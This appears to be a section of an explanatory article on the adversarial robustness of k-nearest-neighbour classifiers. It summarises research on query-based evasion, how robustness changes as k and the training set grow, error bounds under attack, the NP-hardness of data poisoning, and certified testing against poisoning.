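For a 1-NN, Głuch and Urbanke analyse data on two parallel line segments in the plane, one for each label. To do nearly as much damage as a fully informed attacker could, an attacker needs a number of queries that grows in proportion to the number of stored points. The boundary at each place depends only on the few stored points nearby, so what the attacker learns in one place is almost useless elsewhere. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that similar bounds hold with more features. They also discuss why attacking linear classifiers and neural networks might take far fewer queries.

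In this example the classifier uses Euclidean distance, k = 1 and two features, so anyone who knew the stored points could easily compute the best attack. The protection lasts only while the stored points stay secret, whereas NP-hardness holds even when the attacker has all of them. The bound also covers attacks on the whole distribution, and a spammer who wants to get one message through may need far fewer queries.

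### How far away the boundary is

Robustness usually refers to the size of the smallest evasion, however long it takes to find. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) studies how this size, measured in Euclidean distance, changes as the training set grows. If k stays fixed, the size shrinks to zero wherever similar inputs can have different labels.

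For example, suppose that 10% of the training examples in a region have the wrong label. With k = 1, the attacker only has to reach the nearest wrongly labelled point, and more data bring that point closer. With k = 3, at least two of the three nearest points must have the wrong label. That happens for about 2.8% of random triples, so a large enough training set will contain such a triple close to almost any input. This hardly lowers accuracy. If 10% of labels are wrong everywhere, the accuracy of a 1-NN classifier approaches 82% as the training set grows, while the smallest change that evades it approaches zero.

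Robustness improves if k grows fast enough with the data. For n examples with d features, a k on the order of √(d n log n) makes the k-NN about as robust, in the limit, as the classifier with the highest possible ordinary accuracy. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that formula gives about 23,000 neighbours, which must still be multiplied by an unknown constant. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri consider such values too high to be practical and propose running a 1-NN on a modified training set instead. Whether k has to be that large is an open question.

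A larger k makes the classifier more robust because it averages out wrong labels. Separately, it makes the best Euclidean attack slower to compute because there are more combinations of neighbours to check.

More data can't remove all the risk. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) compare a classifier's error rate under attack with the best possible error rate without an attack. Up to a factor of two, the difference is the classifier's excess error without an attack plus the share of inputs close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push them across it.

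They derive the best rate that any classifier can guarantee, which has two terms, neither of which includes computing time. The first term shrinks as the training set grows. The second depends on the attacker's reach r, and in the worst case it remains even for a defender who knows the exact data distribution. It is proportional to r when the label probabilities vary smoothly and are close to even for few inputs. In rougher cases it can be proportional to r^0.75, for example, and then halving the attacker's reach reduces it by only about 40%.

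### Poisoning is NP-hard for another reason

In *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022) consider an attacker who instead tampers with the training data, adding points so that as many as possible of a chosen list of inputs get a certain label. They prove that finding the best attack is NP-hard even when k = 1 and the attacker can add only one point.

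Each input on the list has a ball around it that reaches to its nearest stored point. An added point inside the ball becomes the input's nearest neighbour and determines its label, so the attacker looks for a place in as many balls as possible. The proof builds the balls from a graph, one for each vertex and several identical ones for each edge. The balls for an edge and its two ends overlap in pairs, but no place lies in all three. Because each edge has several balls, the best place lies in all the edge balls and in as many vertex balls as possible, without including both ends of any edge. The chosen vertices are therefore a largest set with no edge between them, and the remaining vertices form a smallest vertex cover. For the ring of five streets, the best place lies in 27 of the 30 balls, 25 for the edges and two for the vertices.

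The problem is hard because the attacker is trying to capture many inputs with one point. An attacker who cares about only one input can insert a point right next to it. The theorem also holds for Euclidean distance, where finding the best evasion of a 1-NN takes only polynomial time. Neither hardness result implies the other.

This hardness hasn't made k-NN safe from poisoning either. Vartanian and colleagues give a search method that keeps improving its answer for as long as it runs and a greedy method for adding several points, and they find that k-NN is vulnerable in practice. Compressing MNIST images into fewer features was a better defence, reducing the attack's average effectiveness by as much as 26% while raising the classifier's error by less than 1%.

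Evaluators can combine certificates with attacks here too. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) describes a method that uses approximate reasoning to narrow down the possible training sets, then tests whether any of the remaining ones actually change the label. For most test inputs, it either proved the prediction safe or found a poisoning that changed it.
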